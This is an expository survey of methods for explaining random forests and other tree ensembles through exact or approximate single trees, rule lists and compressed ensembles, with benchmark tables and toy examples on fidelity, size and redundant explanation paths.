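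The shallowest exact tree is never deeper than the sum of the depths of the forest's trees, because joining those trees end to end gives an exact tree within that limit. Some forests need a tree that deep. Suppose each of d trees tests a different feature and votes for class 0 if the value is at most zero, while another d − 1 trees always vote for class 1. Class 0 wins only if all d of the first trees vote for it, so an exact tree needs a path with d tests, which is the sum of the forest's depths.

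### Exact trees for six small forests

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on six data sets on which a forest of ten trees had clearly outperformed a single CART tree. Each tree in the forests had a depth of at most 3, and the researchers divided continuous features into ten levels, which limited the number of split values. For each data set, they trained ten forests, each on a different nine-tenths of the data. The table gives averages over the ten forests.

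| Data set | Cases | Leaves in the forest | Leaves when depth is minimised | Leaves when leaves are minimised | Seconds to minimise depth | Seconds to minimise leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 683 | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 39.09 | 1,381.45 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,907 | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| FICO (credit) | 10,459 | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 17,898 | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
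| Pima diabetes | 768 | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 0.91 | 17.95 |
| Seeds | 210 | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 0.37 | 5.96 |
| Average | | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 6.74 | 234.28 |

The depth limit for these forests is 30, but the shallowest exact trees had an average depth of 9.3. They have many leaves partly because the search minimises only depth, so it can leave unnecessary splits on a branch that is already shallow enough. On COMPAS, the trees with the fewest leaves were just as shallow as those found by minimising depth, and had less than a third as many leaves. But minimising leaves can also make a tree deeper. On the diabetes data, it raised the average depth from 9.6 to 15. Minimising depth first and leaves second was a good compromise, with an average depth of 9.3 and 266.4 leaves.

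For COMPAS, FICO and HTRU2, the exact tree with the fewest leaves was smaller than the forest it replaced, so these forests contained redundancy that a single tree could remove without losing fidelity. A person could read the 12-leaf HTRU2 tree fairly easily. The COMPAS and FICO trees are harder, with paths of up to about nine tests and nearly 40 leaves, more than the 32 that Bastani and colleagues' users could manage. The breast cancer forest has only slightly more leaves than the others (61.1, compared with 42.6 to 55.7), but its smallest exact tree has an average of 890, so no search could find a readable exact tree for it.

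The three data sets with several thousand cases have much smaller exact trees than the three with fewer than 800. An experiment by Vidal and colleagues on the FICO data suggests a reason. The search took less time for forests trained on larger samples. With more data, the trees in a forest vary less, so they use fewer different split values and produce fewer regions. Six data sets are too few to establish a general rule, and they also differ in other ways.

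Exact trees also varied greatly in size between forests trained on nearly the same data. Any two of the ten training sets shared eight-ninths of their cases, yet the smallest exact tree had from 4 to 107 leaves on FICO and from 10 to 105 on COMPAS. The forests had between 40 and 55 leaves on both data sets, so their size was a poor guide to the size of the exact tree. An exact tree is completely faithful to one forest, and retraining that forest can change the tree from a few leaves to about a hundred.

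### When the search takes too long

Computing time rose steeply with the number of features and much less with the number of trees. Vidal and colleagues therefore designed a faster version that still guarantees an exact tree but not the smallest one. At each node, it samples 1,000 cells and chooses the split with the largest information gain. If all the sampled cells have the same class, it uses an integer programming solver (a general tool for problems with yes/no choices) to check whether any cell in the region has a different class. Splitting continues if the solver finds one, and the region becomes a leaf if the solver proves there is none.

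This version took 0.28 seconds on average, and its trees were 22.5% deeper and had 20.1% more leaves than the best possible. The gap was largest on the breast cancer data, where both figures were between 44% and 49%. The method also handled a data set with 50 features and more than 130,000 cases in under a minute. Its trees are exact because of the solver's proof, but they are larger than necessary because it chooses splits greedily. In the toy forest, it would split on x first because that split has the larger gain, and it would return a tree of depth 3 instead of 2.

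### Removing branches that no training case reaches

Most leaves of the breast cancer trees contain no training patients. Each forest was trained on about 615 patients, so at least 1,660 of the 2,279 leaves in an average exact tree must be empty. Some may describe impossible combinations, such as Vidal and colleagues' example of a patient who is both male and pregnant. Like a joined tree, the smallest exact tree still has to reproduce the forest's predictions for such patients.

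Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned the trees from the bottom up. If one side of a split contained no training cases, they replaced the split with whatever was on the other side. The next table shows the effect on the minimum-depth trees. An exact tree always has the same accuracy as the forest.

| Data set | Leaves before pruning | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
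| Breast cancer | 2,279.4 | 35.9 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| COMPAS | 119.9 | 31.2 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| FICO | 71.3 | 15.8 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| HTRU2 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Pima diabetes | 460.1 | 79.0 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Seeds | 450.9 | 21.5 | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Average | 567.0 | 32.8 | 80.4% | 80.3% |

Pruning the trees with the fewest leaves gave even smaller trees, averaging 16.3 leaves with the same average accuracy of 80.3%. The pruned FICO trees had 12 leaves and the COMPAS trees 11.4, again with no change in accuracy.

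The pruned trees are much smaller, but they are no longer exact. They still agree with the forest on every training case, because pruning removes only branches that no training case follows, but they aren't guaranteed to agree on other inputs. Vidal and colleagues measured the pruned trees' accuracy on test cases but not how often they agreed with the forest. The drop in accuracy on the breast cancer data implies that the pruned tree and the forest disagreed on at least about five of the 683 patients. The number could be higher, because cases where the pruned tree was right and the forest wrong would offset some of the losses. On the diabetes data, accuracy rose slightly, which also suggests disagreement.

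Test cases, like training cases, rarely reach the removed branches, so unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that the pruned tree agrees with the forest there. Pruning also doesn't distinguish impossible inputs from rare ones. A forest's prediction for a pregnant man doesn't matter, but a loan applicant with an unusual combination of income and debt will still receive a decision.

The effect of pruning can depend on which exact tree one starts with. Suppose no training case falls in the toy forest's fourth cell, where x is from 3 to below 5 and y is at least 3. One exact tree splits first at x = 3, then at y = 3, then at x = 5. In this tree the fourth cell has its own leaf, so pruning removes the leaf and assigns the cell to class B. Fidelity over the rectangle falls to 87.5%. In the tree that splits first on y, the fourth cell shares a leaf with the neighbouring cell where x is below 3. That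 leaf contains training cases, so pruning changes nothing and the tree remains exact. The two trees made identical predictions before pruning, and the training data gave no reason to prefer either one.

Vidal and colleagues did not settle how much the empty regions contribute to a forest's performance on new data, but their pruning results suggest that these regions contribute little for inputs that resemble the training cases.

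### The best tree of a fixed depth

Pruning makes an exact tree smaller but doesn't control its final size. Suknaic's master's thesis, *Approximate Born Again tree ensembles* (2021), which Vidal co-supervised, instead fixes the depth in advance. It adapts the dynamic programme to find the tree of that depth with the highest fidelity to the forest. The search weights each cell by either its volume or its share of the training cases, and maximises the total weight of the cells where the tree and the forest agree.

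If F(R, d) is the largest weight that a tree of depth d can match in region R, then F(R, 0) is the total weight of the most common class in R. For larger d,

F(R, d) = the maximum, over all possible splits of R, of F(left side, d − 1) + F(right side, d − 1).

In the toy forest, with x from 0 to 8 and y from 0 to 6, a single split at x = 3 or x = 5 matches the forest on 42 of the 48 units of area, while a split at y = 3 matches it on only 30. With a second level of splits, a tree that starts with either x split cannot match more than 42, but one that starts with y = 3 can match all 48. Adding a level to the best tree of depth 1 therefore gains nothing, and an exact tree of depth 2 requires a different root.

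Suknaic also tested two faster methods. The greedy one keeps only the most promising split at each node, so it would stay at 42 in the toy forest. Beam search follows the three most promising splits and would find the exact tree.

The experiments began with 62 data sets and forests of 10 to 50 trees. Suknaic dropped a data set if any method exceeded 30 minutes on any of its ten forests, which left 21. Many of these are small, with as few as 24 cases. The averages below are weak evidence about the harder problems that timed out. Cells are weighted by their share of the training cases. The forests averaged 86.2% accuracy.

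| Depth | Fidelity of the best tree on training cases | Accuracy of the best tree | Accuracy with beam search | Accuracy of an ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91.8% | 81.1% | 79.5% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 83.6% | 82.6% | 82.0% |
| 6 | 96.9% | 85.4% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

At depth 6, the best trees were on average within one percentage point of the forests' accuracy. The beam search trees were about two points below the forests and no more accurate than ordinary trees trained on the original data, so imitating the forest improved accuracy only with the full search. Some datasets differed widely from these averages. On the tic-tac-toe data, the best tree of depth 6 was 86.0% accurate and the forest 93.6%. On an artificial logic problem called Monks-1, the best tree classified every case correctly, while the ordinary tree was 83.4% accurate.

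The gap between accuracy and fidelity is especially clear on FICO. The best tree of depth 6 had an accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 70.2% for the forest, but it agreed with the forest on only 87.8% of the training cases. No tree of that depth that uses only the forest's split values could have agreed on more of them. If the two models disagree equally often on new applicants, the forest is right and the tree wrong for about 6.2% of them, and the reverse for about 6.0%. A lender could therefore replace the forest with the tree and lose almost no accuracy, but if the lender used the tree to explain the forest's rejections, roughly one in eight rejected applicants would get an explanation for a different decision.

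Suknaic proves that a tree's error rate on new data is at most the forest's error rate plus their rate of disagreement on the sample, plus an allowance for sampling error. For FICO, the first two terms alone add up to 42%, compared with the tree's observed error rate of 30%. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which the forest is right whenever the two disagree, while on FICO the forest was right in only about half of the disagreements.

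### Exactness only where inputs are likely

As another compromise, Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring an exact match in only part of feature space. The dynamic programme can start from a single box instead of the whole space, or consider only regions that contain data. For instance, an auditor could request an exact tree only for applicants under 25. Such a tree never needs to be deeper than the one for the whole space.

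Other recent work also guarantees identical predictions, but produces a smaller ensemble instead of a single tree. FIPE, which Emine, Forel, Malek and Vidal published in 2025, looks for new weights for an ensemble's trees so that as many as possible have a weight of zero and can be removed. It starts with a small set of inputs on which the predictions must stay the same. A solver then searches the whole feature space for an input where the reduced ensemble and the original disagree. FIPE adds any such input to the set, recalculates the weights, and repeats until the solver proves that no disagreement remains. It could not remove any trees from the toy forest, because no weighting of just two of them matches the forest's predictions in all six cells.

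*PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) restricts the solver's search to plausible inputs. It scores each input by how unusual its combination of feature values is, then uses held-out data to set a threshold. With 99 held-out inputs and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new input from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of falling below the threshold, where the reduced ensemble is certain to match the original. In a two-dimensional example, FIPE reduced 30 trees to 11 because it had to preserve small details in an almost empty corner, while PINE reduced them to 4. Across 12 public data sets, PINE improved compression by up to 30% with similar fidelity.

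This compromise is better defined than removing empty branches from an exact tree, because a user of PINE knows in advance roughly how many future inputs the guarantee covers and can check whether a particular input is among them. The coverage figure relies on future inputs coming from the same source as the held-out ones, so it may be wrong if, say, a lender enters a new market.

*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) also creates new trees that can each replace several old ones. According to the paper, earlier methods that build new models to match the ensemble exactly, such as Vidal and colleagues' search, typically produce trees more complex than the ensemble's own. *PACE* requires a match only where an input is plausible and the original ensemble's top class leads by more than a chosen margin. The paper justifies the margin by arguing that equally accurate models often disagree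 on close cases, so one model's choices there are arbitrary and need not be copied.

That is reasonable when the aim is a smaller model that predicts equally well. It is much less suitable for explaining a model already in use, since its close decisions affect people too. In the toy forest, four of the six cells have two-to-one votes. A guarantee covering only larger margins would apply to just the two unanimous cells, and any one of the three trees could replace the forest, including the one that does not use x.

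## Twelve ways of approximating a forest compared on the same data

Most inventors of surrogate methods test them on data they chose themselves, against one or two other methods. In 2026, Mairhöfer and colleagues ran twelve methods on the same forests. They measured how well each method reproduced the forest's predictions and, separately, how closely it matched the features the forest's trees use. Methods that did well on one measure often did badly on the other.

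### The methods and the rules of the comparison

The team ran 11 simulations, repeating each 100 times with new data, and used 67 public data sets, 28 with numerical outcomes and 39 with categorical ones. On each public data set, the team trained each method on nine-tenths of the cases and tested its predictions on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. Every forest had 500 trees.

| Method | What it learns from | What the reader gets | Tested on classes? |
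|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Forest's predictions | One weighted sum of features | No |
| Plain tree (CART) | Forest's predictions | Tree with one value per leaf | Yes |
| CTree | Forest's predictions | The same, with split features chosen by statistical tests | Yes |
| MOB | Forest's predictions | The same, with a different test | No |
| SLIM | Forest's predictions | Tree with a formula in each leaf | No |
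| GUIDE | Forest's predictions | The same, with split features chosen by tests | No |
| RuleFit | Forest's predictions | Weighted rules and linear terms | Yes |
| SIRUS | Forest's predictions | Weighted rules that recur in many trees | No |
| Node harvest | Forest's predictions | Weighted average of overlapping rules | No |
| inTrees | Forest's trees and true outcomes | Ordered list of rules | Yes |
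| Most representative tree | Forest's trees | One tree picked from the forest | Yes |
| Artificial representative tree | Forest's trees and true outcomes | New tree made from the forest's splits | Yes |

The first nine methods need only query access to the forest, and the last three need structural access. The comparison also includes a plain tree trained directly on the true outcomes as a reference.

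To keep the surrogates similar in size, the team generally required every leaf to hold at least a tenth of the training cases, so a tree could have at most ten leaves and nine splits. It likewise limited RuleFit and inTrees to about nine conditions. The limit did not work for node harvest, which can combine any number of overlapping rules, or for a tree picked from the forest, whose size is already fixed.

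### Trees with a formula in each leaf

An ordinary leaf holds a single value, so a tree can only approximate a slope in steps. Suppose a forest's predicted medical cost rises by 5 per year of age for smokers and by 2 for non-smokers, over a ten-year age range. Each leaf can cover a rise of at most 2 if it is to stay within 1 of the forest's prediction, so the tree needs 25 leaves for smokers and 10 for non-smokers. If each leaf can hold a linear formula, one split on smoking is enough.

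*Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes SLIM, a method that builds trees of this kind. At each node it tries every candidate split, fits one formula to the model's predictions on each side, and picks the split with the smallest total squared error. It stops when the best split no longer improves the fit enough. Each formula adds up a separate effect for each feature, so only the splits can capture interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

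GUIDE first chooses the feature to split on, by testing whether the current formula tends to predict too high or too low for certain values of that feature, and then looks for the split value. This reduces the bias of exhaustive searches, such as those in SLIM and CART, towards features with many possible split values, which have more chances to score well.

Hu and colleagues tested SLIM on boosted trees trained on simulated data. When the true effects were additive, pruning removed every split, and the single remaining formula explained 99.8% of the variance in the model's predictions. After they added interactions, a 32-leaf tree explained 99.2% on test data. They found that many leaves hard to interpret, so they pruned the tree to 12, which explained 98.5%. This drop of 0.7 percentage points corresponds to a 73% increase in the mean squared difference from the boosted model, from 0.071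 to 0.123.

### From a forest to a list of rules

The paths through a forest's trees are already thousands of rules. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014) introduced inTrees, a method that shortens these rules and picks a few.

To shorten a rule, inTrees removes one condition at a time and checks how much the error grows. In Deng's example, a rule with three conditions has an error of 0.1. Removing the third condition doubles the error, so that condition stays. Removing the second raises the error to 0.104, and this 4% relative increase is below the 5% threshold, so that condition is dropped. Next, inTrees finds the rule with the lowest error, breaking ties by wider coverage and then by fewer conditions. It adds that rule to the list, sets aside the cases the rule covers, and repeats the search on the rest. The first rule on the finished list that fits a new input gives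 the prediction.

RuleFit turns each rule into a yes/no feature and fits a regression with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Liu and colleagues point out that it can keep or drop a rule but can't shorten one. Node harvest takes a weighted average of the means of the rules that apply to an input. If two apply, with means of 10 and 20 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it predicts 12.5. SIRUS limits the split values so that the same rules turn up in many trees, then keeps the most frequent rules.

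In this comparison, RuleFit, node harvest and SIRUS each grew a new forest on the predictions of the forest they were meant to explain, then selected rules from the new forest. Only inTrees used paths from the original forest.

### Which methods matched the forest's predictions

SLIM deviated least from the forest on 23 of the 28 numerical data sets. The linear model was among the best three on 14 of them but beat SLIM on only three. GUIDE was among the best three on 12 of those 14, so the predictions of many of these forests may be close to a single weighted sum of the features. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend the linear model where it matches the forest about as well as SLIM, because one set of coefficients is easier to interpret than several.

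The limit on tree size favoured SLIM. A plain tree with ten leaves can return only ten different predictions, whereas a SLIM tree of the same size has a formula in each leaf. SLIM's lead therefore shows that formulas work well when a tree has few leaves, but not that SLIM would beat a plain tree with as many adjustable numbers.

Only six of the twelve methods were tested on classification, because the available software for the others did not support it or, in the case of SIRUS, handled only two classes. These tests also excluded the linear model. inTrees had the best average rank, followed by CTree and the plain tree. inTrees did best on the smallest data sets and on those with the most features, while the plain tree did best on the largest data sets.

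inTrees' success is surprising, because it chooses its rules by their error on the true outcomes and never tries to copy the forest. But two accurate classifiers can't disagree very often, because they agree wherever both are right. Numerical predictions offer no such shortcut, and there inTrees did poorly. It and RuleFit were the least accurate methods on the numerical benchmarks, and in some simulations they predicted worse than the average outcome would have.

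No method was closest to the forest in every simulation with a numerical outcome. GUIDE and the linear model were closest when effects were linear, SIRUS when two subgroups followed different rules, SLIM when a curved interaction linked two features, and node harvest in a harder mix of curves and interactions. In another simulation, the features were the seven segments of a digital display, some of them wrongly lit, plus 17 irrelevant features. Among the trees, the reference tree, which was trained without the forest's predictions, agreed most with the forest there.

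Mairhöfer and colleagues present their main results as ranks, which don't show how far apart the methods are. SLIM would have the same 23 first places whether it left 1% or 20% of the forest's variation unexplained. The ranking can help a user choose which method to try, but the user still has to measure the fidelity of the result.

### How large the surrogates were

The artificial representative trees were the smallest, with two to five splits in the simulations. The plain tree, CTree, MOB, SLIM, RuleFit and inTrees generally stayed below ten splits or conditions. SIRUS used about 15 conditions, the linear model up to 77 coefficients, and node harvest up to 103 splits. The most representative trees had 25 to 76 splits in the classification simulations and reached 671 in one numerical simulation.

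The figure of 671 splits seems inconsistent with the minimum node size the team reports for the forest, which is a tenth of the training cases, or 500 of the 5,000 in that simulation. If the software had split only groups of 500 or more, no level of a tree could have had more than ten such groups, and 671 splits would have needed at least 68 levels. Elsewhere the team describes the forest's trees as unconstrained, which fits the figure better. This matters for the fidelity results because a forest of large trees is likely to be harder to imitate than a forest of small ones.

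The counts for SLIM and GUIDE leave out most of what a reader would have to understand. On the Boston housing data, a SLIM tree with four leaves has a size of three because it has three splits, but it can contain 56 numbers, since each leaf has a constant and a coefficient for each of the 13 features. GUIDE often made no splits, so its size counts as zero even though it contains a complete linear formula.

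This also distorts one of the study's combined scores,

score = n log(mean squared error) + 2 × size,

where n is the number of test cases and lower is better. A linear model with 77 coefficients pays a penalty of 154, and an unsplit GUIDE model pays nothing. With 1,000 test cases, the linear model needs a squared error about 14% lower just to draw level. In two simulations the linear model was the most accurate method, yet GUIDE had the best score, and the way of counting may be the reason.

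### Which features the surrogates used

In a simulation, the team knows which features affect the outcome and which are noise. The simulation that produced the 671-split trees had 8 features that affected the outcome and 92 noise features. The table shows the median share of each group used by five of the methods.

| Method | Features with an effect | Noise features |
|---|---|---|
| Node harvest | 87.5% | 0% |
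| SIRUS | 75% | 0% |
| RuleFit | 62.5% | 0% |
| Linear model | 100% | 23.9% |
| Most representative tree | 100% | 100% |

Of all the methods, the most representative tree had the highest structural similarity to the forest but the lowest fidelity. A reader who used it to judge which features matter would have been wrong about 92 features out of 100.

This result comes from how the team measured structural similarity. They compared the surrogate with each tree in the forest, calculated the share of features that one used and the other did not, and averaged these shares. Because a forest's trees often split on noise features, a surrogate that avoids them scores as dissimilar. If every tree in the forest had used all 100 features, node harvest, which used seven relevant features and no noise features, would have differed from them on 93% of features, while the most representative tree would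 have differed on none.

A low score can therefore mean that a surrogate relies on different features from the forest, or that it omits features that many trees use but that have little effect on the combined prediction. A high score is not very informative when there are few features. In a simulation with only two, ten methods scored perfectly because they all used both.

### The two players who decide the match

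Deng's exclusive-or simulation shows how high fidelity and low structural similarity can occur together. A coach picks 10 of 20 players at random. The team wins if exactly one of players 1 and 2 plays, and loses otherwise. The other 18 players don't affect the result. Mairhöfer and colleagues trained on 100 such teams and tested on another 100.

The rule is simple, but a tree that chooses one split at a time has trouble finding it. A team wins with probability 10/19, about 53%, whether or not player 1 plays. A first split on player 1 therefore does not help on average, and in a sample of 100 teams some irrelevant player will often look better by chance. The forest makes the rule even harder to find because it considers only four randomly drawn players at each split, and about 63% of these draws include neither player 1 nor player 2.

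The trees consequently fill up with irrelevant players. From a forest that Deng trained on this problem, inTrees extracted 1,923 conditions. The four combinations of players 1 and 2 were the most frequent pairs, each in about 4 to 5% of the rules, but a combination of players 5 and 12 followed closely at 3.4%. inTrees reduced all this to three lines:

- If player 1 is out and player 2 is in, the team wins.
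- If player 1 is in and player 2 is out, the team wins.
- Otherwise, it loses.

This is exactly the rule that generated the data. As a description of the forest, it leaves out most of what the trees contain.

In the new comparison, RuleFit agreed with the forest's predictions most often on this problem, followed closely by inTrees and the artificial tree. But RuleFit had low structural similarity, while the most representative tree had the highest but used most of the irrelevant players. The artificial tree had the best balance of the two measures, and both it and inTrees used exactly the two relevant players.

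RuleFit could do this because it learns only from the forest's final predictions. Suppose that including player 12 switches 20 trees to predicting a win and another 20 to predicting a loss. The majority stays the same, so the forest's prediction doesn't show that those 40 trees used player 12. RuleFit then grows its own trees on these predictions, and nothing in its training rewards using the same players as the original trees. Different sets of rules can also give the same answers for most of 100 test teams, so matching the forest's answers doesn't show that RuleFit uses the same players.

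RuleFit's rules are therefore good evidence of what the forest will predict, but not of how its trees arrive at the prediction. Mairhöfer and colleagues warn against assuming that a surrogate makes decisions the way the forest does just because their predictions match. However, the low structural score doesn't prove that RuleFit was wrong about which players influence the forest. One could check by swapping player 12 for another irrelevant player in many teams and counting how often the forest's prediction changes. If it hardly ever did, RuleFit would be right to leave player 12 out, even though many trees split on it. The structural score records only whether a feature appears, so it can't show whether that feature affects the predictions.

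Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, call agreement on predictions external fidelity and agreement on the decision process internal fidelity. A common test of internal fidelity compares how the two models rank the features by importance. This test is less sensitive to a feature that appears in many trees but does little in any of them. They observe that researchers who study rule extraction from ensembles have usually compared methods by accuracy and neglected both kinds of fidelity.

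### How much depends on the settings

Mairhöfer and colleagues (2026) used the settings recommended in the original publications where there were any and otherwise the software's defaults, as many users would, rather than tuning the methods to each data set. An earlier comparison suggests that this choice could have changed the ranking. In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) tested SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree on three simulated problems. On one problem, with boosted trees as the model to explain, they varied the minimum improvement SLIM requires to make a split. Lowering it from 15% to 5% increased the average number of leaves from 2.3 to 14.3 and the explained variance from 96.3% to 99.1%. At 10%, the value Mairhöfer and colleagues used for GUIDE, GUIDE's trees had anywhere from 2 to 14 leaves over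 100 runs. Some of GUIDE's models in the 2026 study may therefore have stayed unsplit as much because of the default setting as because of the forest.

MOB and CTree were less sensitive to their settings. Herbinger and colleagues also tested stability by checking whether trees grown on different samples put the same pairs of cases together in a leaf. MOB and CTree were generally more stable than SLIM and GUIDE on problems with smooth interactions. But when the interactions depended on yes/no features, SLIM and GUIDE found the right subgroups with four leaves, while MOB and CTree split on another feature and had lower fidelity despite using many more leaves. The 2026 comparison did not test stability, so it is unknown whether SLIM, which had good fidelity there, would produce a similar tree from a second sample. Its results for MOB and CTree also do not directly extend the earlier ones, because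 it used constants in their leaves, while Herbinger and colleagues used linear formulas.

The team did not prune the plain tree or the reference tree, to keep the size limit uniform. They acknowledge that pruning might have given both trees a better balance of accuracy and size.

### Missing results and missing readers

Some averages cover only the data sets on which a method worked. Node harvest produced results for just 13 of the 28 numerical data sets, and nine of those were smaller than the median. The artificial trees and RuleFit exceeded the 24-hour limit on every attempt for two large data sets. On the prostate cancer data, SLIM failed in seven of the ten test rounds, so its result there comes from only three. The software may also be hard to keep running. CRAN, the main archive of packages for the programming language R, removed node harvest in 2022 and both inTrees and SIRUS in January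 2026 after their maintainers left technical problems unresolved.

The data were also tidier than the data in many real problems. The team removed the features with the most missing values, then dropped every case that still had any, which cut one heart disease data set from 123 patients to 55. It also merged any category that held less than 20% of cases into an "other" group.

The comparison includes only methods with working R software, and it has no exact trees and no method that generates new inputs for the forest to label. Two of the four researchers, Laabs and Szymczak, had helped to develop artificial representative trees, and five of the eight numerical simulations came from the paper that introduced those trees. This could have favoured their method, but it did not have the highest fidelity.

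The comparison is still far broader than earlier ones. Aria, Cuccurullo and Gnasso (2021), in *A comparison among interpretative proposals for Random Forests*, compared inTrees with node harvest on six data sets. inTrees was slightly more accurate, but they did not measure fidelity to the forest or the size of the explanation. The newer results support inTrees for predicting classes across 39 data sets. They can't show whether it is better than node harvest, which the team ran only on numerical outcomes.

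None of these comparisons had people use the explanations. Mairhöfer and colleagues counted splits, conditions and coefficients as a stand-in for readability, but following one path through a tree with nine splits is a different task from adding up the weights of several overlapping rules. The counts can't show which task a doctor would get right more often, or whether either would help the doctor notice a mistake in the forest.

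## What can be misread in a single decision tree

Perfect fidelity guarantees only that the tree's predictions match the ensemble's. Readers may also assume that the feature at the root matters most and that every test on a path is a reason for the prediction, but either may be untrue.

### Different trees with the same predictions

The three-tree forest from the first section predicts A if x is below 3 and B if x is at least 5. Between those values, it predicts A if y is at least 3 and B otherwise. Five different four-leaf trees reproduce these predictions exactly, four with x at the root and one with y. A large enough change in x can alter the prediction for any input, but y affects it only where x is at least 3 but below 5, which is a quarter of the rectangle. A reader who saw only the tree with y at the root could easily conclude that y matters more than x.

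Whether a feature appears in an exact tree is better evidence about the ensemble than where it appears. Every exact tree must test each feature that can change the prediction, and an exact tree with the fewest possible leaves tests only those features.

In *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) measured how often differently shaped trees are the same classifier. They call two trees decision equivalent if they make the same prediction for every possible input. For each of four data sets, they listed all trees of depth 3 or less that scored within 0.01 of the best one, where the score is the error rate plus a small penalty per leaf. They then counted the different classifiers among them. The table gives averages over five runs.

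| Data set | Near-optimal trees | Different classifiers, earlier method | Different classifiers, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12,785 | 2,135 | 641 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 | 436 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 4,657 | 4,267 |
| FICO (credit) | 8,086 | 1,154 | 752 |

COMPAS had about 20 trees for each classifier. The earlier method found fewer duplicates because it treats all tests as unrelated yes/no questions. In the toy example, one exact tree tests x at 3, then y, then x at 5, and another starts with y. They disagree on only one combination of answers, in which x is below 3, x is not below 5, and y is at least 3. No number is below 3 but not below 5, so the trees are equivalent, but the earlier method would count them as two classifiers.

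Comparing every pair of COMPAS trees would take about 82 million checks. The new method instead keeps a list of test inputs on which no two classifiers found so far make all the same predictions. A tree with a new pattern of predictions on these inputs must be a new classifier. If its pattern matches that of an earlier tree, the program compares the two directly. It either proves them equivalent and discards the new tree, or finds an input on which they differ and adds that input to the list. Each tree therefore needs at most one direct comparison.

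A tree may also be equivalent to a smaller one. Finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, but McTavish and colleagues can do it for shallow trees. Their program makes a table with a row for each leaf and a column for each test, and marks an answer as unknown if the path to the leaf doesn't determine it. It then searches for the smallest tree that classifies every row correctly, sending rows with unknown answers down both branches. The resulting tree makes the same prediction as the original for every input.

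The same duplication occurs inside ensembles. In AdaBoost ensembles of 100 trees trained on COMPAS, only about a quarter of the trees were distinct classifiers. Merging the duplicates and simplifying the rest removed 80% of the leaves without changing any predicted probability. On FICO, the same steps removed 22%.

The method still counts some trees as different when they differ only on impossible inputs. In the breast cancer data, for example, a cell nucleus with a large area cannot have a tiny perimeter, but the program doesn't rule out such inputs. The true number of different classifiers for this data is probably lower than the number in the table.

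Equivalent trees also complicate tests of stability. If two runs returned the two toy trees above, a node-by-node comparison like the one Bastani and colleagues used would find different splits at the root, even though both trees classify every input the same way.

### Tests that don't affect the prediction

In the toy tree that tests x at 3, then y, then x at 5, an input with x = 6 and y = 5 passes through all three tests and gets class B. But the forest predicts B whenever x is at least 5, so y doesn't affect this prediction. If B meant that a lender had rejected an application, the applicant might try to change y for no benefit.

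An abductive explanation leaves out such tests. It is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, so removing any value from the set would break the guarantee. For x = 6 and y = 5, the value of x alone guarantees class B. An input with x = 4 and y = 1 also gets class B, but its explanation needs both values.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) applies this idea to whole paths. It calls a path redundant if ignoring one of the features it tests would not weaken the guarantee. The table compares three of the exact toy trees, with x and y uniform over the rectangle.

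| Order of splits | Depth | Redundant paths | Average number of tests per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| y at 3, then x at 3 or 5 | 2 | 2 of 4 | 2.00 |
| x at 3, then y at 3, then x at 5 | 3 | 1 of 4 | 1.94 |
| x at 3, then x at 5, then y at 3 | 3 | None | 1.88 |

Minimising depth, one of the options in Vidal and colleagues' search, can make individual explanations longer, because the shallowest tree has the most redundant paths and needs the most tests on average.

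Even a path with no redundant conditions can include more conditions than are necessary to guarantee the prediction for a particular input. In the second tree, an input with x = 6 and y = 1 reaches the leaf for "x at least 3 and y below 3", which predicts B. Both conditions are necessary to guarantee B for every input on that path, but for this input, x = 6 is enough.

For some models, every exact tree has redundant paths. Izza and colleagues prove this with a rule that predicts "yes" if any of its yes/no features is "yes". Suppose a clinic refers any patient with at least one of ten warning signs. A "no" on the first test leaves the same problem with nine signs, whichever sign the tree tests first. The tree must therefore have a path of ten tests in which the first nine signs are absent and the last is present, although the last sign alone justifies the referral.

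They also prove that a tree has no redundancy only if the rules formed by its paths don't overlap and contain no unnecessary conditions. The third toy tree meets this standard, but they argue that few trees in practice will.

### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues grew trees on 67 public data sets with two programs, IAI and ITI. IAI is designed to produce interpretable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of 6. ITI usually grew deeper ones. On average, 32.1% of paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees were redundant. These paths covered 20.1% of feature space in the IAI trees and 37.7% in the ITI trees. Real cases don't spread evenly over that space, so the share of people who would get an unnecessarily long explanation could be higher or lower.

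Individual trees vary widely around these averages. In a 22-leaf IAI tree for evaluating cars, 19 paths were redundant, and on average 45% of the features on those paths were unnecessary. A 61-leaf tree for recognising handwritten digits had no redundant paths. Larger trees can have a much higher share of redundant paths than smaller ones trained on the same data. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), an earlier paper by the same team, reports that on mortality data, 8% of paths were redundant in a 56-leaf IAI tree, compared with 61% in a 433-leaf ITI tree that was only two percentage points more accurate.

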